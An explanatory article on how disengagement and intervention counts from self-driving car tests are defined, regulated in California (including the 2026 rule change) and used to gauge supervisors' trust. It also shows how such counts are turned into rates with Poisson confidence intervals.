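# Disengagement and Intervention Metrics as Measures of Trust in Autonomous Systems

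## What interventions are and why they are read as signs of trust

Disengagement and intervention metrics count the times a person takes control from an autonomous system or otherwise steps in to correct it. They are best known from tests of self-driving cars, in which a trained employee sits behind the wheel and the company logs each time the employee takes over. Engineers use these counts to judge how well the car drives, while researchers who study how people work with machines use similar counts to judge how much the person trusts the car.

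For example, a test car driving itself down a city street approaches a delivery van double-parked half across the lane, and does not slow as early as a careful human driver would. The safety driver, an employee whose job is to watch and step in, brakes, steers around the van by hand and switches the automation back on at the next junction. The log records this as one line. An engineer who later reads it wants to know whether the car was failing. That depends on whether its sensors had detected the van and whether it would have stopped or pulled out in time. The manager who trains the safety drivers reads the same line and wonders whether this driver trusts the car too little and took over when it was about to brake anyway.

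Researchers have asked both questions about the same set of takeovers. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a converted Volkswagen running open-source driving software in ordinary traffic on a suburban route. They traced many of the takeovers to the software, including cases in which the car stopped behind a parked vehicle and could not plan a way past it. They attributed others to the safety driver's lack of trust. An expert annotator later used the vehicle's recordings to classify the takeovers. Some had prevented a probable accident. In those the team called "precautionary", the car was behaving incorrectly but would likely have recovered. In the "false positives", the car had stayed within safe and legal bounds.

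Recordings of that kind are good evidence that a takeover was unneeded, but much weaker evidence of why the driver made it. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said that his company's drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other people on the road. A safety driver who pulls round the van to let the queue behind get moving would produce a false positive without distrusting the system.

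A *disengagement* occurs when the person or the system switches off autonomous mode. Legal definitions cover only some of these events, while in everyday speech the word covers nearly all of them, including a planned stop at the end of a test. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that writes testing guidance, found the word so loose that AVSC (2019) explains it once and then avoids it. An *intervention* is any human action that overrides, corrects, stops or rescues the system, whether or not autonomous mode ends. A driver who presses the accelerator to close a gap while the car keeps steering has intervened without disengaging autonomous mode.

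Disengagements can also happen without an intervention. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving automation for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* One cause they found is that the system switches itself off when the steering-wheel sensors detect too little contact from the driver's hands. This kind of disengagement, if it reflects trust at all, suggests that the driver trusts the system too much.

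An intervention is *needed* if without it the system would have caused or failed to avoid a harmful outcome, and *unneeded* if the system would have avoided harm on its own. An intervention is *missed* if the situation called for one but the person acted too late or not at all. Intervention counts leave out the cases where the person never acted.

### Who is watching, and who is responsible

The meaning of a takeover depends on the job of the person in the seat. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard the industry takes its vocabulary from, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 4.

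At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does the rest of the driving, including watching the road and supervising the system. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a table of roles from SAE in which the Level 2 driver takes over the whole task "whenever required or desired". Because drivers can take over by choice, a Level 2 takeover does not necessarily indicate a fault.

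At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on. The person, whom the standard calls a fallback-ready user, must take over when the system issues a request to intervene. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures. If something breaks, it might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. Its makers may design it so that nobody on board can take over.

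All of this holds only inside the system's *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic conditions for which its makers designed it. A taxi built for one mapped city centre is Level 4 only there. If the makers of a car excluded streets too narrow for passing a parked van, a driver who takes over on such a street is using the car as designed, so the takeover is not a sign that the car failed or that the driver distrusts it.

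The standard's roles describe what each party is meant to do under the system's design, which may differ from what people do. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A car can therefore go unsupervised for minutes at a time even though someone is responsible for supervising it.

Prototypes complicate the scheme because they can have a human driver even when their design does not require one. A Level 4 car under test has a safety driver because the test is meant to establish whether the car works as designed. AVSC calls this person the in-vehicle fallback test driver, whose only responsibility is the safe operation of the vehicle while the automation is driving. The driver must anticipate failures and control the car when one occurs. Unlike the fallback-ready user of a finished Level 3 car, the safety driver cannot count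 on a request to intervene, because the most important failure may be one that the car's software has not detected.

AVSC also wants candidates to be interested in new technology without being naively confident in it, and to "expect and anticipate failure". Their training covers the strengths and weaknesses of each type of sensor, so that they can adjust their trust as conditions change, and prepares them to take control before a situation becomes unsafe. According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), safety drivers learn to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. A well-trained safety driver therefore brakes for the van early and on purpose, so an early takeover may be evidence of little beyond good training.

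Safety drivers are one kind of *supervisor*. The term also covers the owner of a Level 2 car, the remote operator who helps a stuck vehicle, and the user who watches a software agent work. Their jobs differ, and so does the burden of stepping in.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will further someone's goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose by it. For a supervisor, trust means believing that the system will perform well when something is at stake, and the concept applies only in those situations.

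*Reliance* is what the supervisor does, which is either to leave the system in control or to take over. Lee and See distinguish it from trust by describing a sequence in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may be too busy to switch the automation on, or may trust it and still feel more confident driving by hand. Trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, mention another usage, in which people merely rely on objects and reserve trust for whatever could betray them. Anyone counting takeovers needs the simpler distinction between what a supervisor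 thinks and what a supervisor does.

Suppose a safety driver has passed the same loading bay forty times. Each time a van was blocking the lane and the car slowed down and went round it, so she is confident it will do so again. Then her employer requires drivers to take manual control whenever a vehicle obstructs the lane, and on the forty-first trip she takes over. She still has high trust in the car even though she isn't relying on it at that moment, but the log entry is the same as it would be for a frightened beginner. Conversely, a driver with serious doubts about the car may keep her hands off the controls a second longer because the test plan requires her to see what it does.

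The Tesla users in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews disengaged when they distrusted the system or expected it to fail. They also disengaged because a passenger was uneasy, because they wanted to avoid another driver's anger, because the trip was short or ended in a driveway the car could not handle, and because they enjoy driving. A simple count of disengagements does not distinguish between these reasons.

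Trust and reliance describe the supervisor, whereas *trustworthiness* describes how well the system actually performs. Wischnewski and colleagues separate the trustworthiness a user perceives from the system's actual trustworthiness, and *calibration* is the match between them. Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system's performance warrants in the situation at hand, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Very low trust can therefore be well calibrated if the car performs badly.

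In their 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on it *misuse* and the neglect or underuse of it *disuse*. Lee and See give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit. Over-trust tends to produce misuse and under-trust tends to produce disuse, but both links are loose. The driver who obeys the rule about obstructed lanes is arguably underusing the car, but not because of under-trust. The ship is the more worrying case for anyone who counts interventions, because a log of the crew's corrections to the navigation system would have been blank for that whole day.

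Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in what the system can do. With poor resolution, a large improvement or decline in the system changes trust only a little. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part or function. A safety driver can trust the car completely to stay in its lane and hardly at all to judge the gap beside a parked van. A single figure for "her trust in the car" would hide that difference.

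Over-trust is especially hard to observe. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) says it exists when the driver trusts the system and the system cannot handle the driving task. The driver does not fully know the system's limits, and the system has no direct access to the driver's state of mind, so neither can observe both conditions at once. The paper's example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Level 2 car's camera failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. The driver had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes of driving before the crash. Liu and Hiraoka infer over-trust from this, probably correctly. But they are inferring the driver's beliefs from steering-wheel contact, and they could do so with some confidence only because the crash had already shown what the car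 could not do.

### One gap, two readings

An *intervention rate* is the number of interventions divided by *exposure*, the amount and kind of operation during which one could have happened. Its inverse is the average gap between interventions, in miles, hours or tasks. Longer gaps are read as signs of higher trust because someone who lets a car drive for a long stretch without intervening presumably trusts it more than someone who keeps taking the wheel.

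Researchers have proposed careful versions of this idea. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that when a person and a system share a task, too much engagement by the person may indicate under-trust, while passivity usually comes with over-trust. Calling engagement "too much" requires some notion of how much trust the system deserved. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, treat trust as impossible to measure directly and note that researchers often use acts of reliance as a proxy. When people can replace the system, or have attention to spare for supervising it, reducing its autonomy may signal that their trust has fallen. Dekarske and colleagues also warn that, unless researchers are careful, measures of reliance may capture nothing beyond reliance itself.

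The industry also reads the gaps between interventions as a measure of how well the car drives. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) described the company's disengagement report to the State of California as one indication of its cars' progress. Two years later, a Robohub post on the new reports judged that only Waymo and Cruise had figures "suggesting real capability", though it also called disengagements a messy statistic. Both readings are reasonable, because drivers take over less often when the car drives better and when they trust it more.

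The gap between interventions depends on both the car's quality and the driver's trust. A long gap can come from a car that seldom errs and an alert driver who catches every error, or from a car that errs often and a driver who has stopped checking. Short gaps are just as ambiguous, since a poor car with a well-calibrated driver can produce the same log as a good car with a nervous one. Reading the gap as trust assumes that the car and the roads stayed the same, and reading it as quality assumes that the driver did. Neither assumption is safe for long in a test programme, because engineers keep changing the software and drivers keep revising their opinion of the car as they watch it drive.

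## Choosing which events to count

Miles per intervention depends on which logged events are counted as interventions. That choice can change the result twentyfold for the same car and driver.

In a hypothetical month of testing, a car drives 1,000 miles in autonomous mode and leaves that mode 40 times. Sixteen of these are scheduled ends of test runs. Five happen at the edge of the area the company has mapped, and three when heavy rain puts the car outside its operational design domain. Four times the car detects a fault and hands control back. The safety driver chooses to take over the other 12 times: twice to prevent a probable collision, six times as a precaution while the car is coping, and four times for comfort or courtesy. The car averages 25 miles between events if the company counts all 40, and 500 if it counts only the two probable collisions.

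### How each choice moves the figure

A disengagement is *system-initiated* when the automation gives up control or asks the driver to take it, and *driver-initiated* when the driver takes over unprompted. If a car hands back control four times in 1,000 miles, a company that counts only those handbacks reports an average of 250 miles between disengagements. That figure depends on how well the car monitors itself, because software that misses more of its own errors hands back control less often and so has a higher average. It also reflects almost nothing of the driver's opinion of the car. Counting driver-initiated events captures some of that opinion, but how an event is classified can depend on timing. If a driver sees a hazard and brakes half a second before the warning would have sounded, the event is driver-initiated, whereas with a slower driver in the same car it would have been system-initiated.

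The number of planned disengagements depends on the test schedule. A company that tests on five-mile loops will have ten times as many per mile as one that tests on fifty-mile routes, so there is good reason to leave them out. Excluding them from the invented month removes 16 events and lengthens the average gap between events from 25 miles to 42. However, "planned" can be interpreted broadly. A company that requires drivers to take over at every obstructed lane could classify those takeovers as planned because it expects them, even though none was scheduled. Takeovers at a loading bay, which may be the hardest place on the route, would then go uncounted.

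A count can also be restricted to takeovers that safety required. This estimates how often the car would have come to harm without the driver's intervention, which is what most readers of the figure want to know. However, someone has to judge what would have happened. The driver makes that judgement in a second or less, with a view of the street. An analyst can make it later, from the recordings or with counterfactual simulation, and may work for the company whose figure is at stake. The restriction also excludes unneeded takeovers, which are the ones that would show a driver's under-trust.

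Takeovers for comfort, courtesy and precaution are the hardest to sort because all three can look the same in the vehicle's data. A company that wants to exclude comfort and courtesy takeovers but keep precautions has to ask drivers for their reasons and rely on the answers. In the invented month, excluding the planned stops and the four comfort and courtesy takeovers gives a gap of 50 miles, and also excluding the six precautions raises it to 71. Counting all three kinds makes a company with polite and careful drivers look worse than one whose drivers wait, and it gives drivers who know that managers watch the figure a reason to wait a little longer before taking over.

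The last choice is whether to count takeovers at the edge of the operational design domain. These reflect how wide the domain is more than how well the car drives inside it. Leaving out all eight of them, along with the planned stops, lengthens the gap to 63 miles. But a company that may leave them out can also improve its figure by defining the domain more narrowly, because takeovers on the awkward streets it excludes no longer count. There is a case for treating map limits and weather limits differently. The company knows in advance where its map ends, but rain arrives during the drive and somebody has to notice that conditions have changed. A driver who keeps the automation on as the rain gets heavier may be trusting it too much, and a count that omits weather exits provides no baseline for detecting this.

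### California's rule until 2026

California has tried three times to settle these questions in law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test on public roads. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), starting in 2014 the state required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year. The requirement did not cover cars operating under a deployment permit, which is the permit for a commercial service.

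For a car with a test driver, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if it happened after a failure in the technology was detected, or if safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". This wording comes from the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. For a driverless car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

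That wording excluded planned stops, courtesies and arrivals at the edge of the map. It also excluded precautions, unless safety had actually required them. Six events from the invented month qualify: the four detected faults and the two probable collisions. The reported gap between events would therefore be 167 miles.

The definition used the word "requires" but did not specify who was to judge what safety required, or when. One company could accept its drivers' word, while another could review each takeover afterward and discard those that turned out to be unneeded. The two could report different totals from identical logs, and each could defend its own. The annual reports did include some context: the type of road, a plain description of the facts, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the event. Even so, when the California DMV released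 the last full set of reports in February 2026, it cautioned against using them to compare companies. Its summary of the reports was also looser than the legal text, describing takeovers prompted by technology failures "or other concerns", which could include many precautionary ones.

### The proposal to count nearly everything

In April 2025 the department proposed to remove the judgement about safety. Under the text that California DMV (2025) put out for comment, a company testing with a driver would have had to report any deactivation that the driver "determines to be appropriate". It would also have had to report deactivations after the system detected its own anomalous behaviour, deactivations to avoid leaving the operational design domain (because of rain, for example), and any time the car brought itself to a safe stop. The only exceptions were expected disengagements that were part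 of a planned test or happened at the domain's geographic boundary.

Under this text, the invented month has 19 reportable events, or one every 53 miles on average. A company that had been reporting one every 167 miles would suddenly have appeared to perform about three times worse.

In return, the reports would have given readers far more detail. Companies would have reported monthly instead of annually, giving the time and coordinates of each event, the vehicle's identification number and the software version it was running. They would have chosen a primary cause from a fixed list, and a secondary one where it applied. The list separated errors in perception, prediction and motion planning from hardware faults, breaches of the design domain and the actions of other road users. If a car failed to slow for a double-parked van, for example, the chosen cause would have shown whether the company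 blamed the software that detects objects or the software that plans a path round them.

The software version would have been especially useful for separating the quality of the car from the driver's trust in it. If takeovers become rarer while the version stays the same, a change in the car's programming cannot explain the drop, and the analyst can look to the roads and the drivers. But the listed causes all concerned the car and its surroundings, and none covered a driver's unease or wish to be polite. A company would have had to report a courtesy takeover, presumably under the action of another vehicle or driver. The public would have learned roughly how many takeovers were discretionary, but little about why drivers made them.

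### What California adopted instead

The industry opposed the expansion. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a driver is on board, rather than because the automation failed. They said disengagements therefore had the weakest connection with safety of the measures under discussion. Commenters also objected to the burden of reporting so many harmless events. In its December 2025 draft, California DMV (2025) cited comments in favour of reporting system failures "in lieu of disengagements". The department accepted the argument and concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

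This is a strong objection to the April proposal, since a single total would have combined near-collisions with takeovers made out of courtesy. Fixed categories would have partly answered it, because readers could have excluded the discretionary takeovers. The objection is much weaker against the rule that was actually in effect. The department wrote that the former rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. That fairly describes the department's own proposal, but the former rule covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required, which left out routine takeovers. Companies may have reported more than the rule required, in which case the department was describing their practice. Either way, a given company's total in the old figures may or may not include precautionary takeovers.

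The new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, replace the disengagement report with separate reports on system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles travelled.

The closest successor to the old count is the report of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the failure as a malfunction, in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of that work on a sustained basis, including situations in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Each month, companies must report every time a test driver took over in response to such a failure. They must give the time, the coordinates and a description of the cause, using categories that range from software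 and hardware to weather, construction and other road users.

The old rule depended partly on whether safety required the takeover, while the new one depends on whether something malfunctioned. Both conditions usually hold when a sensor fails, but only the first may hold when every component is working and the car makes a bad decision, such as misjudging how fast a cyclist is approaching. The driver's takeover may prevent a collision, yet it is debatable whether one misjudgement is a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". The phrase "degraded or inhibited" and the inclusion of software issues among the causes support reporting it, but a company could argue for the narrower reading. In the invented month, leaving out the two probable collisions gives four reportable events, an average of one every 250 miles, while including them gives six, or one every 167 miles.

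Takeovers at the edge of the design domain raise a similar problem. The rules define a driver's *fallback*, taking over the driving or stopping the car safely, to include a response to leaving the domain. But they require reports only of takeovers in response to a system failure. If a driver takes over because it has started to rain, the takeover need not be reported, though it probably should be if the rain has blinded a sensor.

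The new text is stricter than the old one about simulation. Companies must report every qualifying failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended. Without that clause, a company could replay a takeover in simulation, find that the car hit nothing, and leave the event out. The April 2025 proposal contained a similar clause for disengagements. The company still decides whether a reportable failure occurred.

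The other reports cover some events that disengagement reports never did. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane by a driverless car that cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The state needed a measure like this because driverless cars accounted for nearly half of the more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and an ordinary takeover is impossible with nobody in the driver's seat. The committee notes that, until now, the department had learned of these stops from social media and the news. The definition still depends on how the stop ends. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road when traffic signals went dark, then eventually completed their trips. A car that blocks a junction and later drives off by itself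 does not seem to meet the definition, however long it was stopped.

Hard-braking reports depend least on anyone's judgement. Companies must report any braking by the automation that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour). The rule covers only roads with a posted speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, so hard braking on a 25-mile-an-hour street goes unreported. The department first proposed to include all public roads, then narrowed the rule to those where unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision. Supervision can affect this count too, because a driver who takes over early may prevent a hard stop by the car.

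All four reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. The order gives no calendar date, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says only that some provisions applied at once and others would follow over the coming months. Counting from the day of approval, the start date is 26 August 2026. The last annual disengagement reports cover the period up to 30 November 2025, so companies appear to owe the state neither kind of takeover report for the almost nine months in between. Even without this gap, the two series could not be combined into a single trend, because they count different things.

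### Six events under three definitions

The table applies each rule as written to a car with a test driver on board. Companies may have applied the rules more broadly.

| Event | Rule in force until 2026 | April 2025 proposal | Rule adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a failed sensor and hands control to the driver | Counts, as a detected failure | Counts | Counts, as a response to a system failure |
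| Every component works, but the car misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes to prevent a probable collision | Counts, because safety required it | Counts | Unclear: depends on whether the error is a malfunction |
| The driver takes over early behind a parked van, and recordings show that the car was already stopping | Does not count, unless the company accepts that safety required it | Counts, because the driver thought it appropriate | Does not count |
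| The driver pulls round the van to let a queue pass | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Heavy rain begins, beyond what the car's makers designed it for, and the driver takes over | Counts only if safety required immediate control | Counts | Does not count, unless the rain also caused a system failure |
| The car reaches the edge of its mapped area and the driver takes over as expected | Does not count | Does not count, under the boundary exception | Does not count |

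The third row matters most for the study of trust. The driver doubted the car even though it was handling the situation, so this is the clearest candidate for under-trust among the six. Only the proposal that California abandoned would clearly have put such an event on the public record.

### What researchers on trust lose

The department deliberately excluded such events because it wanted data on the automation's performance, free of what it called "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". That aim is defensible for a safety regulator, but researchers who want to know whether supervisors trust the car too little need a record of conservative practices, because each one is a supervisor's decision about how far to rely on the car. If nothing malfunctions, a nervous driver who takes over ten times a day will now generate the same reports of system failures as a relaxed driver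 who never takes over.

Over-trust is no easier to find. One sentence of the adopted text requires companies to report "all" system failures, but the California DMV says in its statement of reasons that this duty applies only when a test driver takes over or performs the fallback in response. A failure that the driver misses leaves no entry unless the car brakes hard enough to trigger a separate report or there is a crash.

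The old reports identified who initiated each disengagement. The new failure reports do not, so a reader can no longer tell whether the driver noticed the trouble or responded to an alarm. The April proposal would have added the software version, but the adopted failure report leaves it out. None of the three texts required companies to identify the driver, even by a code number, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether the same person took over less often as she got used to the car, or whether one cautious employee accounted for half the total.

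Companies can keep a fuller record for their own use than California requires them to report. In a 2020 paper on the safety of its cars on public roads, Waymo used "disengagement" for takeovers in general, not only for those that California's rule made reportable. With a record this broad, an analyst can exclude takeovers made out of courtesy for one purpose and study precautionary ones for another, which is impossible with a list of malfunctions that omits both. A study of drivers' trust on California's roads will therefore need the companies' own logs, which the companies can choose whether to share.

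## Turning counts into a rate with its uncertainty

Twelve takeovers in a month could be a good result or a terrible one, depending on how far the car drove. Dividing the count by the exposure gives the intervention rate, and most published figures are one of its two inverses:

- mean distance between interventions = distance driven in autonomous mode ÷ interventions
- mean time between interventions = time spent in autonomous mode ÷ interventions

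In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) calculated the mean distance and mean time between interventions for a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the UC San Diego campus in the summer and fall of 2019. An onboard device time-stamped every switch between autonomous and manual driving, so the team could exclude manual driving from the exposure. The vehicle drove itself for 89.9 kilometres over 6.9 hours, and averaged 380 metres, or 106 seconds, between interventions. In each intervention, the safety driver drove by hand for an average of 23 metres, which took about 12 seconds.

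Exposure should include only driving during which somebody could have intervened. According to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), Waymo reported 212 disengagements that year, with 3,669,962 test miles driven with a safety driver and 1,188,928 without one. Dividing the miles with a driver by the disengagements gives a mean of 17,311 miles. Adding the driverless miles would raise it to about 22,900, although nobody was at the wheel to take over during those miles. Including driverless miles can also distort a trend. Driverless cars drove 36% of California's test miles in 2023 and, by the figures in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), 12% in 2024. The share then rose to nearly half. A mean based on all test miles would have changed with that share even if the cars and their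 drivers had stayed the same.

### Miles, hours or encounters

Miles are a sensible denominator for cars driving at similar speeds on similar roads, and they allow comparison with crash statistics, which usually use miles too. They work badly when speeds differ. The UC San Diego vehicle averaged about 8 miles an hour, with 106 seconds between interventions. A highway truck with the same interval at 65 miles an hour would average 1.9 miles between interventions, eight times as far, though its supervisor would step in just as often. Hours are better for that comparison and for any question about the supervisor's workload.

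Encounters are the best denominator when one kind of situation causes most of the trouble. If a car passes 40 double-parked vans and its driver takes over at 10 of them, the rate is one in four, regardless of how many miles the car drives between vans. But somebody has to define an encounter and log the 30 uneventful ones. Because each encounter either ends in a takeover or does not, the analyst should calculate the uncertainty with the binomial distribution rather than the Poisson model described below.

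Other AI systems need other units of exposure, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests task-hours or tool calls. It also notes that operators rarely record exposure, and without it counts can't be turned into rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) goes further by treating exposure as part of what an evaluation is about, rather than as a correction to apply afterwards.

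A mean hides clusters of interventions, whatever the denominator. Ten interventions in 10,000 miles average one per 1,000 miles whether they were spread over several months or all happened on one morning at the same loading bay. In the second case, the car usually goes far more than 1,000 miles without help but almost no distance at the loading bay, so the mean is a poor estimate for both situations.

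### How much could be chance

A company that repeated a year of testing with the same cars, roads and drivers would not get exactly the same count. The standard way to estimate how much the count could vary is to model it with a Poisson distribution. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the typical model for failure counts. The model assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate. Under those assumptions, the probability of driving a distance *d* without an event is e^(−rate × *d*).

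The exact 95% interval covers the expected counts that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. Suppose a company logs 20 events. If the expected number were 12.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 20 or more. If it were 30.9, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 20 or fewer. The interval therefore runs from 12.2 to 30.9. For any count *n* above zero, a spreadsheet can find the two limits from the chi-squared distribution:

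- lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2*n*)
- upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2*n* + 2)

Here χ²(*p*; *k*) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with *k* degrees of freedom falls with probability *p*. Dividing the limits by the exposure gives an interval for the rate, and dividing the exposure by the limits gives one for the mean distance, where the upper limit on the count gives the lower limit on the distance. The interval is called exact because it is calculated from the Poisson distribution itself rather than a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small counts. A count of zero needs separate treatment.

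### California's last full year of reports

The last full reporting year under California's old rule ran from December 2024 to November 2025. The counts and mileages below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release in which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog used California DMV data to criticise the robotaxi developer Nuro. Anyone publishing these figures should first check them against the DMV's files and confirm that the mileages exclude driverless tests.

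| Company | Disengagements | Test miles | Events per 1,000 miles | Mean miles between events | Exact 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 174 | 3,346,709 | 0.052 | 19,200 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Zoox | 20 | 1,213,646 | 0.016 | 60,700 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Nuro | 244 | 157,561 | 1.55 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The width of each interval relative to its mean depends on the number of events, not the miles driven. Zoox drove almost eight times as far as Nuro, but with only 20 events, its true mean could plausibly be a third lower or nearly two-thirds higher than reported. Its 2023 mean was even less certain. The Robot Report gives four disengagements in 710,409 miles with a safety driver, or 177,602 miles per disengagement, the highest mean in the state that year. The exact interval runs from about 69,000 to 652,000 miles, and one more disengagement would have cut the mean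 to about 142,000.

Consumer Watchdog wrote that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention". The data do not support this, because 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements, not the maximum. If Nuro's disengagements followed the Poisson model, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles. The group's comparison with 2024 is better supported. Nuro reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles that year, a mean of 2,044 miles with an interval of roughly 1,700 to 2,500. This is far above the interval for 2025, so chance is unlikely to explain the decline. But the change could have come from the software, the vehicles, the routes, the drivers or the way Nuro decided what to report, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

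### Why Zoox's figure does not make it the better system

The intervals for Zoox and Waymo do not overlap either, so the difference between them is probably not due to chance. But the intervals account only for chance variation in the counts, not for differences in what the two companies counted. Such choices changed the mean twentyfold in the invented month of testing described earlier, so the difference does not show that Zoox has the better car or that its safety drivers trust the car more.

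The companies also choose where to test. The Robot Report's article on the 2023 figures noted that Waymo's service area was larger and more varied than Zoox's, which could have produced more disengagements. Companies may also instruct their drivers differently. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* points out that drivers and companies differ in how much doubt they think justifies disengaging. A company that tells its drivers to wait a second longer will report fewer takeovers with the same car.

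The reports leave out much of the driving that companies do. The California DMV says they are not designed for comparing companies, and its listed exclusions include private roads, other states, simulation and all driving under a deployment permit. Waymo says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025, counting all cities and years, while the table includes only 3.3 million California test miles. Once a company moves its most dependable driving into commercial service, only the remaining driving counts as test miles. A company could therefore improve its cars, deploy them on the easier streets and see its reported mean fall.

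### When the rate does not stay constant

Software updates most directly violate the Poisson model's assumption of a constant rate. Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles on an old version with 20 disengagements, and 100,000 on a new version with 5. The means are 5,000 and 20,000 miles per disengagement. Pooling the two gives a mean of 8,000 and an exact interval of 5,400 to 12,400, which contains neither version's mean. Pan and colleagues treat a software change as a repair, after which evidence about the previous version may no longer apply. This requires a separate rate for each version, or a model in which the rate can change over time.

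In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021; cited in later papers as Min et al., 2022) fitted models of the second kind to California's reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Their models were *nonhomogeneous Poisson processes*, in which events are still independent but the rate can rise or fall. A vehicle's expected number of events on a given day is the fleet's rate per 1,000 miles that day, multiplied by the thousands of miles the vehicle drove. The companies had reported mileage only by month, so the team spread each month's total evenly over its days. They tried several curves for the fleet's rate, including some that are standard in software testing and one flexible enough to follow irregular changes.

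| Company | Vehicles | Disengagements | Miles | Mean miles between events | Fitted events per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 12,100 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 8,300 | about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 4,400 | about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 1,700 | constant at about 0.6 |

By the end of the two years, drivers were taking over less often than the two-year means suggest. Waymo's fitted rate for November 2019 is one disengagement every 20,000 miles, compared with its two-year mean of one every 12,100. Hong and colleagues interpret the falling rates as improvement in the technology. That is plausible, but their data didn't include speed, street type, vehicle model or who was supervising. Waymo's later figures are another reason for caution. Its 2025 mean of 19,200 miles per disengagement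 is about what the model gives for late 2019, and it is hard to believe that its cars made no progress in six years. The driving that still needed a safety driver had probably become harder, though changes in reporting could also have contributed.

Events can also cluster by vehicle. During Pony AI's first 200 days in the study, two cars driving very few miles produced all of its disengagements, so its hundredfold improvement may largely reflect what those two cars were doing. Hong and colleagues tested for differences between vehicles by giving each one its own multiplier on the fleet's rate, called a *frailty*, and estimating how much the multipliers varied. They found almost no variation at any of the four companies, including Pony AI. For Pony AI, this is weak evidence that the cars had similar rates, because when two cars supply all the early events, a model with a flexible time trend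 can attribute their high rate to the date instead of to the cars.

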